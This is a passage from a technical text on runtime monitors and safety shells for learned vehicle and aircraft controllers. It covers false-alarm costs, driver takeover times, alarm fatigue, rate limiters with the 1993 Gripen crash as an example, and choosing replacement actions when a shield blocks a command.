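$$\text{Availability Cost} = \overline{M_f - M_{f+m}}$$

The first two add up to the system's hazard without the monitor. The safety gain can be negative, since an unneeded intervention can do harm. In one test, a drone had to choose a place for an emergency landing, and a monitor that rejected a good site could leave the drone with a worse one.

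How the scores are defined matters a great deal. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose emergency brake relied on a neural network to detect pedestrians. They ran 53 simulations with various image faults, such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. When they scored each camera frame separately, the monitor looked good, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of only 0.065. They then scored what happened to the car. Without the monitor, 15% of the simulations ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented half of these. Availability fell by 80%. A false alarm on one frame stopped the car for the rest of the run, so a small error rate per frame turned into a very large loss of driving time. (The simulated car stopped instantly and never set off again, which exaggerates the loss.)

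The three numbers can also show that a monitor does nothing useful. In another test, the researchers monitored an image classifier with a simple detector based on the classifier's own features. The safety gain was 0.074, the residual hazard 0.251 and the availability cost 0.154. The first two add up to the classifier's error rate, 32.5%, and the monitor rejected about 23% of the misclassified images. But it also rejected about 23% of the images that the classifier got right, so rejecting images at random at the same rate would have worked just as well.

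Later work, including Dario and colleagues' runway study, has adopted the three quantities. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) also uses them and treats unnecessary interventions as lost availability.

### Why rare hazards make false alarms dominate

A monitor that runs ten checks a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it raises a false alarm on 1 check in 10,000, and errors on different checks are independent, it causes 3.6 unneeded interventions an hour. If a real hazard occurs once in 1,000 hours, even a monitor that detects every hazard has 3,600 false triggers for each true one. If the intervention is full braking, the benefit of preventing one collision has to outweigh the harm from 3,600 unneeded emergency stops, some of which might cause rear-end collisions. Reducing the ratio to one false trigger per true one would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in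 36 million checks.

A false-alarm rate per check is misleading because a monitor makes many checks. If it checks ten times a second and each check has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in an hour's drive is 97%. The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* instead limits the probability of any false alarm during a whole episode, however many checks it contains, as long as the learned barrier is valid. This limit doesn't determine how quickly the monitor raises an alarm when the barrier is wrong.

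Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked out how many false alarms a monitor can afford when an alarm makes the robot stop, reset and start again. In simplified notation, the break-even rate is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,s}{c}$$

where p is the share of runs that would fail, d the share of those that the monitor detects, s the saving from stopping a failed run early, and c the extra cost of a false alarm. For the lack-of-progress monitor, p was 13.7%, d was 88%, s was about 0.09 and c about 1.24 (in units of one reset). That gives a break-even rate of 1%. The researchers had set the threshold on validation data to give 5% false alarms, and on new runs the rate turned out to be 7.25%. A monitor that used the network's internal values, with the same 5% target, reached 26.5%. In both cases it would have been cheaper never to intervene.

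That verdict doesn't carry over directly to cars, because every failure in these simulations was a timeout, so a miss only wasted time. Where a miss can kill someone, s is far larger, and many more false alarms are acceptable. The prevalence p also matters. In simulations with a deliberately weakened network, which failed more often, the monitor based on internal values was worth having in three of six evaluations.

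### Correlated errors and waiting for confirmation

In practice, a monitor's errors tend to come in runs, like the learned controller's, for example when glare lasts for several images. If false detections come in runs of 20 on average, or two seconds, the same 3.6 false detections an hour cause only 0.18 separate interventions an hour, or 180 for each real hazard instead of 3,600. But each intervention is much worse, because braking fully for two seconds slows the car from 20 m/s to 4 m/s in the middle of traffic, while braking fully for a single step slows it by only 0.8 m/s.

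A common way to reduce false alarms is to trigger only after several detections in a row. Schwenger, for example, gives a rule that requires two speed sensors to disagree three consecutive times. If errors are independent, three false detections in a row have a probability of 1 in a trillion, so a false trigger occurs about once in 28 million hours. If each false detection instead has a 95% chance of being followed by another, errors come in runs of 20 on average. About 90% of those runs last for at least three checks, so the number of false triggers per real hazard falls only from 180 to 162.

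Requiring three detections in a row delays intervention by 0.2 seconds while the monitor waits for two more checks. At full throttle, this delay uses up another 5.8 metres and moves the trigger point from 35 metres to almost 41. Checking every 0.3 seconds instead of every 0.1 would add the same delay. The rule also makes real hazards easier to miss. If each check independently has a 90% chance of detecting a real hazard, the first three checks all detect it only 73% of the time. By the fourth check, the rule has triggered 80% of the time, compared with 95% for a rule that requires any three detections out of the last four.

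Implantable defibrillators use rules of this kind, and doctors have tested them in clinical trials. These devices protect a heart rather than a learned controller, but the trade-off is the same. The device gives a shock when the heart beats too fast for too long, and an unneeded shock is painful and possibly harmful. *State of the art of ICD programming* reports that 34% of the fast episodes detected in one group of patients ended by themselves while the device was still charging, typically for 3.3 seconds. This suggested waiting longer, and the ADVANCE III trial compared a rule that required 18 fast beats out of 24 with one that required 30 out of 40. At 200 beats a minute, the longer rule adds at least 3.6 seconds. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that patients with the longer rule had fewer inappropriate shocks and did not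 faint more often.

The waiting time can also depend on how dangerous the hazard is. The implantable defibrillators described in *Comparable Efficacy in Ischemic and Non-Ischemic ICD Recipients* waited 60 seconds at 170 to 199 beats a minute, 12 seconds at 200 to 249, and 2.5 seconds at 250 or more. A car's monitor could similarly require three detections at 100 metres and one at 35. However, raising thresholds can cause a monitor to miss real hazards. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* cites case reports of patients whose abnormal rhythm went undiagnosed because it was slow, and who developed heart failure or acute liver failure.

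## Alerting a human operator

An alert is a signal, such as a tone, a light or a vibrating seat, meant to get a person to deal with a danger the monitor has detected. Because it leaves the learned controller's commands unchanged, it adds safety only if the person notices it, understands it and responds in time. If each of these three steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the alert works for about 86% of the dangers the monitor detects.

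### Warnings and requests to take control

An advisory warning gives a person information while the automation keeps driving, whereas a request to take control means that the automation will soon stop and the person must start driving. Doing nothing can be the right response to a warning, since the person may have looked and found the road clear. If the person does nothing after a request, there may soon be nobody driving, so a request needs a deadline and a plan for what happens if the person misses it.

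*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) contains both kinds. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on motorway-type roads. The system must keep checking that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or head movements. If it cannot confirm this, it gives a warning, which the driver can end by responding appropriately. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the system must issue a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take control.

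In cars with Level 2 automation, where the driver has to watch the road throughout, many takeovers also happen without any request, according to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026). Experiments with alerts therefore cover only some kinds of takeover.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself while the participant reads, watches a film or does nothing. Then a take-over request sounds or an obstacle appears, and the researchers measure how long the participant takes to brake, steer or press a button.

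The studies reported 520 averages for different groups and conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it mainly reflects how people respond when they don't need to hurry. In urgent situations, mostly with a collision 8 seconds away or less, the mean was 2.25 seconds.

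Comparisons within the same study show what makes drivers faster or slower:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Watching or reading something, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

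*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers in these studies were 0.58 seconds faster with a request than without one. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, reports a much larger reduction of 64.7%. Requests helped in both cases, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures the spread between averages, but individual drivers also vary. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites an experiment in which young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic, with a standard deviation of 0.97 seconds, and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. The distribution usually has a long tail of slow drivers, and Zhang and colleagues stress that crash risk depends much more on this tail than on the mean.

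Takeover times on real roads could be longer or shorter than these. The averages leave out participants who never reacted, and most of the studies tested each person more than once, which speeds people up. But participants in a simulator are in no danger, so they may feel less need to hurry. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported. The people at the wheel were probably test drivers watching for trouble, in which case ordinary owners would be slower.

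A fast takeover can still be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues mention several studies in which drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

### Working back from the obstacle

Suppose the driver in the running example needs 2.5 seconds. At 20 m/s the car covers 50 metres in that time and then needs 25 metres to stop, so the alert has to come at

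$$20 \times 2.5 + \frac{20^2}{16} = 75 \text{ metres}$$

An ideal automatic brake could wait until 25 metres. Detection, decision and brake build-up take 0.35 seconds, which would add another 7 metres to both figures at constant speed.

The 75-metre figure is also based on the car holding its speed while the driver reacts. If the learned controller is commanding full throttle, the car covers 59 metres in those 2.5 seconds, reaches 27.5 m/s and then needs another 47 metres to stop. The alert would therefore have to come at about 107 metres.

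A driver who needs 3.5 seconds to take over after an alert at 75 metres has only 5 metres left for braking and hits the obstacle at about 18 m/s (64 km/h). If takeover times follow a log-normal distribution (a common choice for data with a long right tail) with a mean of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second, about 42% of drivers take longer than the mean. Giving 95% of drivers enough time requires an alert at about 112 metres, which allows 4.4 seconds for takeover.

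But an earlier alert is more often unnecessary. A competent controller that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², starts braking 67 metres before the obstacle. An alert set to sound at 75 metres would go off on every such approach, 0.4 seconds before the controller began to brake. The ideal automatic brake would never trigger on these approaches, because the car stays inside the safe set throughout.

Moving obstacles make this worse because the monitor has to predict where they will be. A car at 20 m/s covers 25 metres in 1.25 seconds and 75 metres in 3.75 seconds. If a car ahead accelerates or brakes by 2 m/s² more than predicted, its predicted position is wrong by 1.6 metres after the shorter time and by 14 metres after the longer one, because the error grows with the square of the prediction time.

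Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and concluded that outcomes improve when drivers get more time than they need to take over, but worsen when they get far too much. One reason is that drivers can mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The researchers propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer, instead of using a fixed time for everyone, though they say this approach needs further study. It would require the shell to monitor the driver as well as the car.

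### Alarm fatigue

People who hear many false or irrelevant alarms become desensitised to them, and may respond late, ignore them or switch them off. This is called alarm fatigue, and some of the best figures on its cause come from hospitals. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports a count of every monitor alarm for 461 patients in five intensive care units over 31 days. There were 2,558,760, many of them silent text messages. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

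Four nurse scientists then used the stored recordings to check 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, and found that 88.8% were false. Even the movement of brushing one's teeth could set off an alarm. Many of the true alarms didn't require action either. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

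The study counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded, so it is better evidence of alarm burden than of alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues also describe a widely publicised death, reported in 2010, in which a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate* cites 98 alarm-related incidents that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, reported for 2009 to 2012. Eighty of them ended in death, though some of the incidents may not have involved alarm fatigue.

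The process industries try to limit how many alarms an operator receives. A widely used guide is *Alarm Systems* (2024) by EEMUA, a British-based association of engineering equipment users. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the 1999 guidelines set a goal of fewer than one alarm per ten minutes and treat two as manageable and five as likely to be too many. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports the same upper limit of two per ten minutes, or 12 an hour, over the long term, from the guide and two standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and, according to IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, ends when the rate drops below five.

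Plants don't always meet these limits. Chemical Processing cites a study of 37 operator consoles that found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation. The hospital beds in Drew and colleagues' study each produced about 1.3 alarms per ten minutes, so a nurse looking after two would also be over the limit.

A low alarm rate reduces the operator's workload but doesn't make the alarms believable. The monitor from the earlier base-rate example gives 3.6 false alarms an hour, or 0.6 per ten minutes, which is well within the industrial goal. But it gives 3,600 false alarms for every real hazard, so a driver would soon learn to ignore it. The alarms also have to become more accurate, for example by adjusting the settings to the individual patient or machine. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which training that included individual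 alarm settings reduced both false alarms and alarm fatigue.

### A request with an automatic fallback

UN Regulation No. 157 requires the car to stop itself if a request goes unanswered. The original version took effect in January 2021 and allowed automated lane keeping only up to 60 km/h. The figures below come from the 01 series of amendments, which has been in force since 4 January 2023 and raised the limit to 130 km/h. The United Nations treaty record lists further amendments up to January 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) lists Supplement 4, which mainly concerns lane changes, as adopted.

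For a car that holds 20 m/s until it starts to brake, the sequence looks like this if the driver never responds:

| Time since the request | What the system does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and turns off films and other entertainment on the car's displays | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the request, which must now include vibration | 80 m |
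| 10 s at the earliest | Starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" with hazard lights on, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s² | 200 m |
| 15 s | Has brought the car to a standstill | 250 m |

The system keeps driving for the first 10 seconds, so the car stays under control if the driver is slow to respond. If the driver takes hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only after confirming that they are attentive, for instance by checking that they are looking at the road.

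Ten seconds is almost four times the mean takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' data. That should be enough for most alert drivers, and the automatic stop covers those who are asleep or ill. But a car stopped in a motorway lane is also a hazard, so systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre to reach a safer place to stop.

The whole sequence takes 250 metres, so it suits problems such as the end of the motorway, bad weather or a sensor fault, but is far too slow for an obstacle 75 metres ahead. If only braking at 5 m/s² or more could prevent a collision, the regulation requires the car to begin an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver, with full braking if necessary. At 20 m/s, the car reaches this point 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres from the obstacle. The minimum risk manoeuvre may also start immediately after a severe failure of the vehicle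 or the system.

### When an alert is enough

The main advantage of an alert is that a false one does little harm. The driver looks up, sees an empty road and carries on, without any needless braking. An alert also needs no connection to the brakes, so a fault in the shell cannot stop the car by mistake. A person can also use knowledge that neither the controller nor the monitor has. A driver might recognise the obstacle as a plastic bag, or understand that a police officer is waving traffic onto the hard shoulder.

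The main disadvantage is that people respond slowly. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds is about seven times slower than the automatic shell, which takes 0.35 seconds in total. Reliable automation makes this worse by giving people little practice. If a real hazard occurs once in 1,000 hours, someone who drives for an hour a day meets one about every three years. In Zhang and colleagues' data, drivers were a second faster the second time they took over, and half a second faster when they could see the request coming. This driver would have neither advantage, and at 20 m/s the car travels 20 metres in each extra second.

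Such a driver has also had little reason to keep track of the traffic. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the situation looked back at the road and switched to manual mode sooner. Zhang and colleagues suggest training drivers to take over and using longer-range sensors to give them more time, since redesigning the takeover request may bring only small gains.

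Alerts work best when a hazard develops slowly compared with the person's response. If the temperature in a chemical reactor will reach its limit in ten minutes, an operator has time to check a second gauge and decide what to do. A car at 20 m/s reaches an obstacle 25 metres away in 1.25 seconds, which leaves no time for an average driver to respond.

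## Limiting the size and rate of commands

A limit takes effect within one control step and needs no driver, so it can still do something when the car is 25 metres from the obstacle. The simplest is a clamp, which cuts every command to a fixed range. If the range runs from u_min to u_max, the command sent to the car is

$$u_{\text{act}} = \min\big(u_{\max},\ \max(u_{\min},\ u_{\text{des}})\big)$$

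With a range of −8 to +1, a command of +3 reaches the engine as +1, and a command of −5 passes unchanged.

For a rate limiter that lets the command change by at most r per step, the command in step k is

$$u_{\text{act},k} = u_{\text{act},k-1} + \min\big(r,\ \max(-r,\ u_{\text{des},k} - u_{\text{act},k-1})\big)$$

If the car is coasting and r is 1, a controller command held at +3 reaches the engine as +1, +2 and +3 in successive steps.

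### What a few comparisons can guarantee

A clamp takes two comparisons. A rate limiter also needs a subtraction, an addition and one stored number. Even a very cheap processor can do this ten times a second with no noticeable load. Neither formula contains the distance or the speed, so neither needs a model of the car while it runs, and a faulty radar cannot change how they limit a command.

For the same reason, a clamp passes a command of +1 whether the obstacle is 200 metres away or 25. To keep the car in the safe set, the clamp would have to allow only commands that are safe in every state, and on the boundary of the safe set the only safe command is −8.

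A clamp does limit how quickly the spare distance can shrink. At 20 m/s, a cap of +1 means that it shrinks by at most 22.5 metres per second, compared with 27.5 at full throttle. During the 0.35-second delay from the earlier example, the car therefore uses up 7.9 metres instead of 9.9, so the monitor can intervene at 33 metres instead of 35. A rate limiter helps less, because a wrong command still gets through if it lasts. If a coasting car 40 metres away receives a full-throttle command, it uses up its 15 spare metres in 0.56 seconds with the limiter and 0.52 without it.

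A clamp that is always on needs no monitor and cannot raise a false alarm, but it also restricts good commands. With a cap of +1, the car takes 20 seconds to reach 20 m/s from a standstill, instead of less than 7. The range must also allow for emergencies. A clamp of ±3, which might give a comfortable ride, would lengthen the stopping distance from 25 metres to 67.

### Reduced operating modes

A shell can cap a quantity that the commands affect, such as speed, instead of the commands themselves. *Cyber–Physical Systems* calls this a degraded mode of operation and gives the example of a car limited to 80 km/h after its antiskid control fails. If the fault reduces the maximum safe deceleration from 8 to 5 m/s², the stopping distance from 130 km/h rises from 82 to 130 metres. From 80 km/h, it is only 49 metres even with the fault, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

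The car in the running example gains nothing from this cap, since it is travelling at 72 km/h. With the fault it needs 40 metres to stop. To keep its stopping distance at 25 metres, the shell would have to limit it to

$$\sqrt{2 \times 5 \times 25} \approx 15.8 \text{ m/s}$$

or 57 km/h.

A speed cap requires a speed reading and a monitor that detects the fault. It can also become a corrective intervention. If a car is doing 130 km/h when its antiskid control fails, cutting the throttle may not slow it soon enough, so the shell has to brake. With gentle braking at 1 m/s², the car takes about 14 seconds and 400 metres to slow to 80 km/h.

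### When the limiter delays the brakes

A rate limiter can cause a crash by delaying full braking. In the earlier example, a limit of 1 m/s² per 0.1-second step raises the stopping distance from 25 metres to almost 32, or to about 33 if the braking builds up smoothly instead of in steps. With this limit, a car that starts braking 25 metres from an obstacle hits it at about 10 m/s. If the controller was commanding full throttle just before it switched to braking, the command takes eleven steps to reach −8 m/s², and the car needs almost 39 metres to stop.

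The obvious remedy is to limit increases in the command and let decreases through at once. This restores the 25 metres but creates a new problem, because releasing the brakes is also an increase. Suppose the controller brakes fully by mistake for one step and then goes back to coasting. The limiter releases the brakes over the next eight steps, and the car loses 3.6 m/s instead of 0.8. A better rule limits only the throttle:

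$$u_{\text{act},k} = \min\big(u_{\text{des},k},\ \max(u_{\text{act},k-1},\ 0) + 1\big)$$

| Rule (1 m/s² per step) | To stop from coasting | To stop from full throttle | Speed lost to one mistaken full-brake command |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 25 m | 25 m | 0.8 m/s |
| Limit in both directions | 32 m | 39 m | 0.1 m/s |
| Limit on all increases | 25 m | 25 m | 3.6 m/s |
| Limit on throttle only | 25 m | 25 m | 0.8 m/s |

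All three limits cut a single mistaken command of +3 to +1 when the car is coasting. Only the limit in both directions also reduces a mistaken braking command, but it weakens necessary braking too.

A designer who wants both can make the limit depend on the state. The rate limit could apply in both directions while the car has more than 10 metres to spare, and only to the throttle when it has less. The shell then needs the distance, the speed and the formula v²/16, so it loses the main advantage of a simple limiter. (A shell that computes the whole limit from the safe set is already correcting commands, which is the next intervention but one.)

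### How a rate limit causes oscillation

A rate limiter delays large commands longer than small ones. Releasing the brakes takes one step from −1 but eight steps from −8, so a test that uses only small commands will not reveal the longer delays.

Klyde (2022), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*, demonstrates how rate limiting adds delay, using a simple model of an actuator that can move an aircraft's control surface at up to 40 degrees per second. The command swings back and forth about every 1.3 seconds. When the command swings 5 degrees to each side, the surface follows about 0.05 seconds late. At 9 degrees, the surface briefly reaches its top speed in each swing, but the delay hardly changes. At 15 degrees, the surface moves at top speed nearly all the time and reverses only when the returning command meets it, so its peaks come more than 0.1 seconds after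 those of the command.

Such a delay matters because the controller reacts to what the plant does. Suppose a controller tries to hold a car at 20 m/s by braking fully whenever the car is faster and accelerating fully whenever it is slower. For simplicity, suppose also that the controller reacts continuously and the limiter changes the acceleration smoothly, by 10 m/s² per second. The car is coasting at 20.45 m/s. After 0.3 seconds it has slowed to 20 m/s, but it is braking at 3 m/s², and the limiter needs another 0.3 seconds to release the brakes. By then the speed has fallen to 19.55 m/s. The same then happens in the other direction, so the speed keeps swinging between 19.55 and 20.45 m/s, with each full cycle taking 1.2 seconds. Any further delay, for example in a sensor, makes the swings grow. Without the limiter, the car would reach 20 m/s in 0.06 seconds and stay there.

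A control loop's phase margin is the extra delay it can tolerate, measured in degrees of one oscillation cycle. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), who worked on the JAS 39 Gripen fighter at Saab, give 45 degrees, or an eighth of a cycle, as typical for a modern unstable fighter. They warn that a saturated rate limiter drastically reduces this margin.

### The Gripen crash in Stockholm

The Gripen is aerodynamically unstable, so a computer has to keep moving its control surfaces to hold it steady. The pilot's commands move the same surfaces. On 8 August 1993, a Gripen crashed during a flying display over central Stockholm. Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the official Swedish accident report, reconstructs what happened.

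The pilot was coming out of a slow turn at 270 metres. He pushed the stick briefly to its right-hand stop, and the aircraft rolled faster than it had in practice. When he corrected to the left and forward, the control surfaces began to move at their maximum rate. The aircraft's response lagged increasingly behind the stick, and his corrections fed an oscillation in both roll and pitch. He then pulled back hard while the stabilising computer, because of the delays, was also raising the nose. The surfaces could not move fast enough to stop the nose from rising, and the aircraft stalled. It had become uncontrollable about 2.5 seconds after the end of the turn. The pilot ejected unhurt. About 15 people on the ground reported injuries, most of them minor.

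The aircraft had a warning for this condition, meant to come on once the surfaces had been moving at their maximum rate for a certain time. To reduce false warnings from some sensors, the developers had delayed all warnings by about a second without analysing how the delay would affect each one. The pilot got the warning too late to recover.

The Gripen also had a cap on operation, a function meant to limit the angle of attack (the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air), the load and the roll rate, taking the aircraft's weight into account. It was unfinished and failed to hold the angle of attack in the crash. Even a finished version would have had to work through control surfaces that were already moving as fast as they could.

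Saab's simulations had shown that the handling deteriorated abruptly once the wing surfaces spent more than about 2% of a task moving at their maximum rate. Beyond that point, test pilots rated it worse than 8 on a scale where 10 means loss of control. The developers also knew that a pilot could make the aircraft stall in this way, but they judged that no pilot would fly like that. The investigators considered that judgement reasonable, but thought the evidence on oscillation should have led the developers to analyse the problem more deeply. They also noted that pilots moved the stick less in the simulator than in real flight.

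The investigators blamed shortcomings in the control system for this crash and for an earlier one in 1989, and Klyde lists both among accidents that involved rate limiting. The case is only limited evidence about shells, because the controller was a person and the decisive constraint was how fast the control surfaces could move. But a rate limit in software causes the same kind of delay. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson describe software limiters on the Gripen's commands, meant to keep the hydraulics from reaching their limit. Klyde also cautions that severe rate limiting can occur without oscillation, and that oscillation sometimes causes the limiting instead of resulting from it.

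### Removing the delay

Saab's later software used filters to remove the delay when the pilot rapidly reversed a command, as FlightGlobal reported after the first flight trials. Engineers call this phase compensation. Suppose the car's limiter has reached −4 on its way to −8 when the controller eases its command to −7. An ordinary limiter keeps increasing the braking to −7, because the car is still braking less than commanded. A compensated limiter starts easing the braking as soon as the command eases, which keeps the car's response in phase with the command.

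The drawback is that the car now brakes at −3 when the controller commands −7. *Phase Compensated Rate Limiters for Alleviation of Pilot-Induced Oscillations* (2005) reports that good designs recover much of the lost phase and keep this temporary error small. But for a car in front of an obstacle, even a brief loss of braking could be worse than an oscillation. *A Brief Study of Conditionally Enabled Phase Compensated Rate Limiters* (2008) proposes a compensator that stays inactive in normal flight, when commands are small.

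Klyde and colleagues' system instead compares the control surface's position with the position it would have in an ideal aircraft. When the surface lags too far behind, the system scales down the pilot's commands and pushes back on the stick so that the pilot can feel what is happening. In flight tests with a modified Learjet, the combination significantly reduced losses of control. A shell could scale down a learned controller's commands in the same way, but pushing back on the stick would have no direct equivalent. The closest substitute would probably be to give the controller an extra input showing the command that actually reached the plant.

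### Learned controllers that never met the limit

That extra input would give the controller information it otherwise lacks, because a limiter makes the car's next move depend on the previous command as well as on the distance, the speed and the new command. At 30 metres and 20 m/s, a command of −8 produces full braking if the car was already braking at 7 m/s², but if it was at full throttle, it still accelerates at 2 m/s². A controller trained without the limiter learned under conditions where the command had the same result in both cases. The delay in braking can also take the car into states that never came up in training, such as 20 m/s at 20 metres, where the controller's output could be almost anything.

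Trained controllers often issue commands that a rate limiter would change a great deal. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (2026), a controller learned to stop a simulated aircraft's uncontrolled rotation, but its commands chattered, switching rapidly back and forth. The paper attributes this to a reward that did not penalise changes in the command. Suppose the car's controller slows down by alternating between −8 and +3 m/s² at every step, which brakes the car at 2.5 m/s² on average. If the car starts from coasting with a limit of 1 m/s² per step, the commands that reach it alternate between −1 and 0 m/s². Average braking falls to 0.5 m/s², and the distance needed to stop from 20 m/s rises from about 80 metres to 400.

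*Deep Reinforcement Learning Control for Disturbance Rejection in a Nonlinear Dynamic System* (2024) reports that a learned controller outperformed a conventional one in 10,000 simulations. The learned controller issued 100 commands a second with no rate limit, which the researchers call unrealistic for real actuators. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the controller would perform with a rate limiter. None of this work tested a controller under a rate limit that was missing from its training, so there is good reason to expect harm from such a limit, but these studies have not demonstrated it.

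Developers can make learned controllers less likely to hit the limit by penalising abrupt changes during training. In *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025), a controller that learned in simulated flight without this penalty ended up switching between extreme commands. With the penalty, a two-stage controller kept its commands within ±6 degrees after 15 seconds of training, but a single-stage version remained aggressive.

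Developers can also train the controller with the limit in place, but a clamp can then distort what the controller learns. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) describes how this happens when a controller learns by trying random commands around an average. Every command beyond the clamp's limit has the same effect as a command at the limit. If the limit is −8 and braking at −8 keeps earning a good reward, training can push the average far past it, say to −20. Nearly all the commands the controller tries are then cut to −8, so it stops finding out whether gentler braking would have worked.

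## Blocking unsafe actions and choosing a replacement

A limiter passes on every command in some reduced form, while a block refuses a command outright. A shell that blocks a command must then choose another one. Ordinary software can refuse a command without replacing it. If an operating system refuses to delete a file, for example, the file stays where it is. A car at 20 m/s has no such neutral state, because its engine and brakes do something in every control step, even if they only let the car coast.

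Suppose the obstacle is 27 metres away, so the car has 2 metres to spare. After one 0.1-second step with command u, the distance is 25 − 0.005u metres and the speed is 20 + 0.1u m/s. The spare distance is then

$$25 - 0.005u - \frac{(20 + 0.1u)^2}{16} \approx -0.255\,u$$

Coasting (u = 0) uses exactly 2 metres and leaves the car on the boundary of the safe set, and any u above 0 takes it outside. At u = +3, the car has 0.77 metres less than it needs to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s even if it brakes fully from the next step on. The shell therefore has to block every positive command and can allow any command from −8 to 0.

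### Four possible replacements

| Replacement for a blocked +3 | Command sent | Spare distance after the step | What the shell needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 m | Nothing |
| The last command | +3, if the car was accelerating | −0.77 m | One stored number |
| The controller's next choice | 0, if it ranks +3, +1, 0, −8 | 0 m | The ranking, and a check of each option |
| A stored safe action | −8 | 2 m | A table computed in advance |

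Taking no action, which lets the car coast, is safe here for only one step. The car is then on the boundary, where it can no longer coast safely. Coasting therefore can't be the fixed default, because a fixed default has to be safe in every state where the shell might use it.

Repeating the last command can be worse. One step earlier, the car was travelling at 19.7 m/s about 29 metres from the obstacle, with 4.7 metres to spare, so the shell correctly accepted +3. If the shell now blocks another +3 and repeats the previous command, the car still receives +3. Holding the last value probably suits plants that change slowly, such as a heating system whose valve has barely moved for an hour.

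A learned controller that chooses from a set of actions often has a second choice available. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) notes that learning algorithms typically give each action a probability that reflects how much reward it can bring. The shell can try the actions in order, starting with the most probable, until one passes the safety check. In the car example, +1 fails by 0.26 metres and coasting passes. A controller that outputs a single number doesn't provide a ranking to try.

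Using a stored safe action requires nothing from the controller. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that keeps a look-up table of such actions, computed before the system goes into service. For the car, one entry would be enough, since −8 is safe everywhere in the safe set, but the car would then brake fully in states where coasting would have sufficed.

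Another option is to take the permitted action closest to the blocked one. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) do this in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, but they warn that it gives no guarantee about long-run performance, and they call the best choice of replacement an open problem. At 27 metres, the permitted action closest to +3 is 0. The car then has to brake fully from the next step and stops right at the obstacle, whereas braking at once would stop it 2 metres short.

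### What a monitor can do to a stream of actions

Enforcement theory, which grew out of research on the security of computer programs, is the study of which rules a monitor can enforce when it receives actions one at a time. Those rules depend on how the monitor can change the stream of actions. The weakest kind of monitor can only stop the stream after the last good action. A suppressing monitor can drop one action and let later ones through, an inserting monitor can add actions, and an editing monitor can do both.

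Stopping the controller's actions is enough to enforce a safety rule, which requires that nothing bad ever happens, because the monitor can stop them just before the first bad one. Stopping does not help enforce a liveness rule, which requires that something good eventually happens.

A shell can block a command without replacing it only if stopping the stream of commands is harmless. Halting a program is harmless, but a moving car needs a command at every step, so the shell must replace any command it blocks, which makes every block an edit. The shell can suppress a one-off command, such as an order to restart a stationary conveyor belt, without replacing it, because the belt then stays still.

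Some editing monitors buffer actions until they have enough information to evaluate the whole sequence. The shields in *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cannot do this because they must correct an output in the same time step as the error.

### Computing a shield by solving a game

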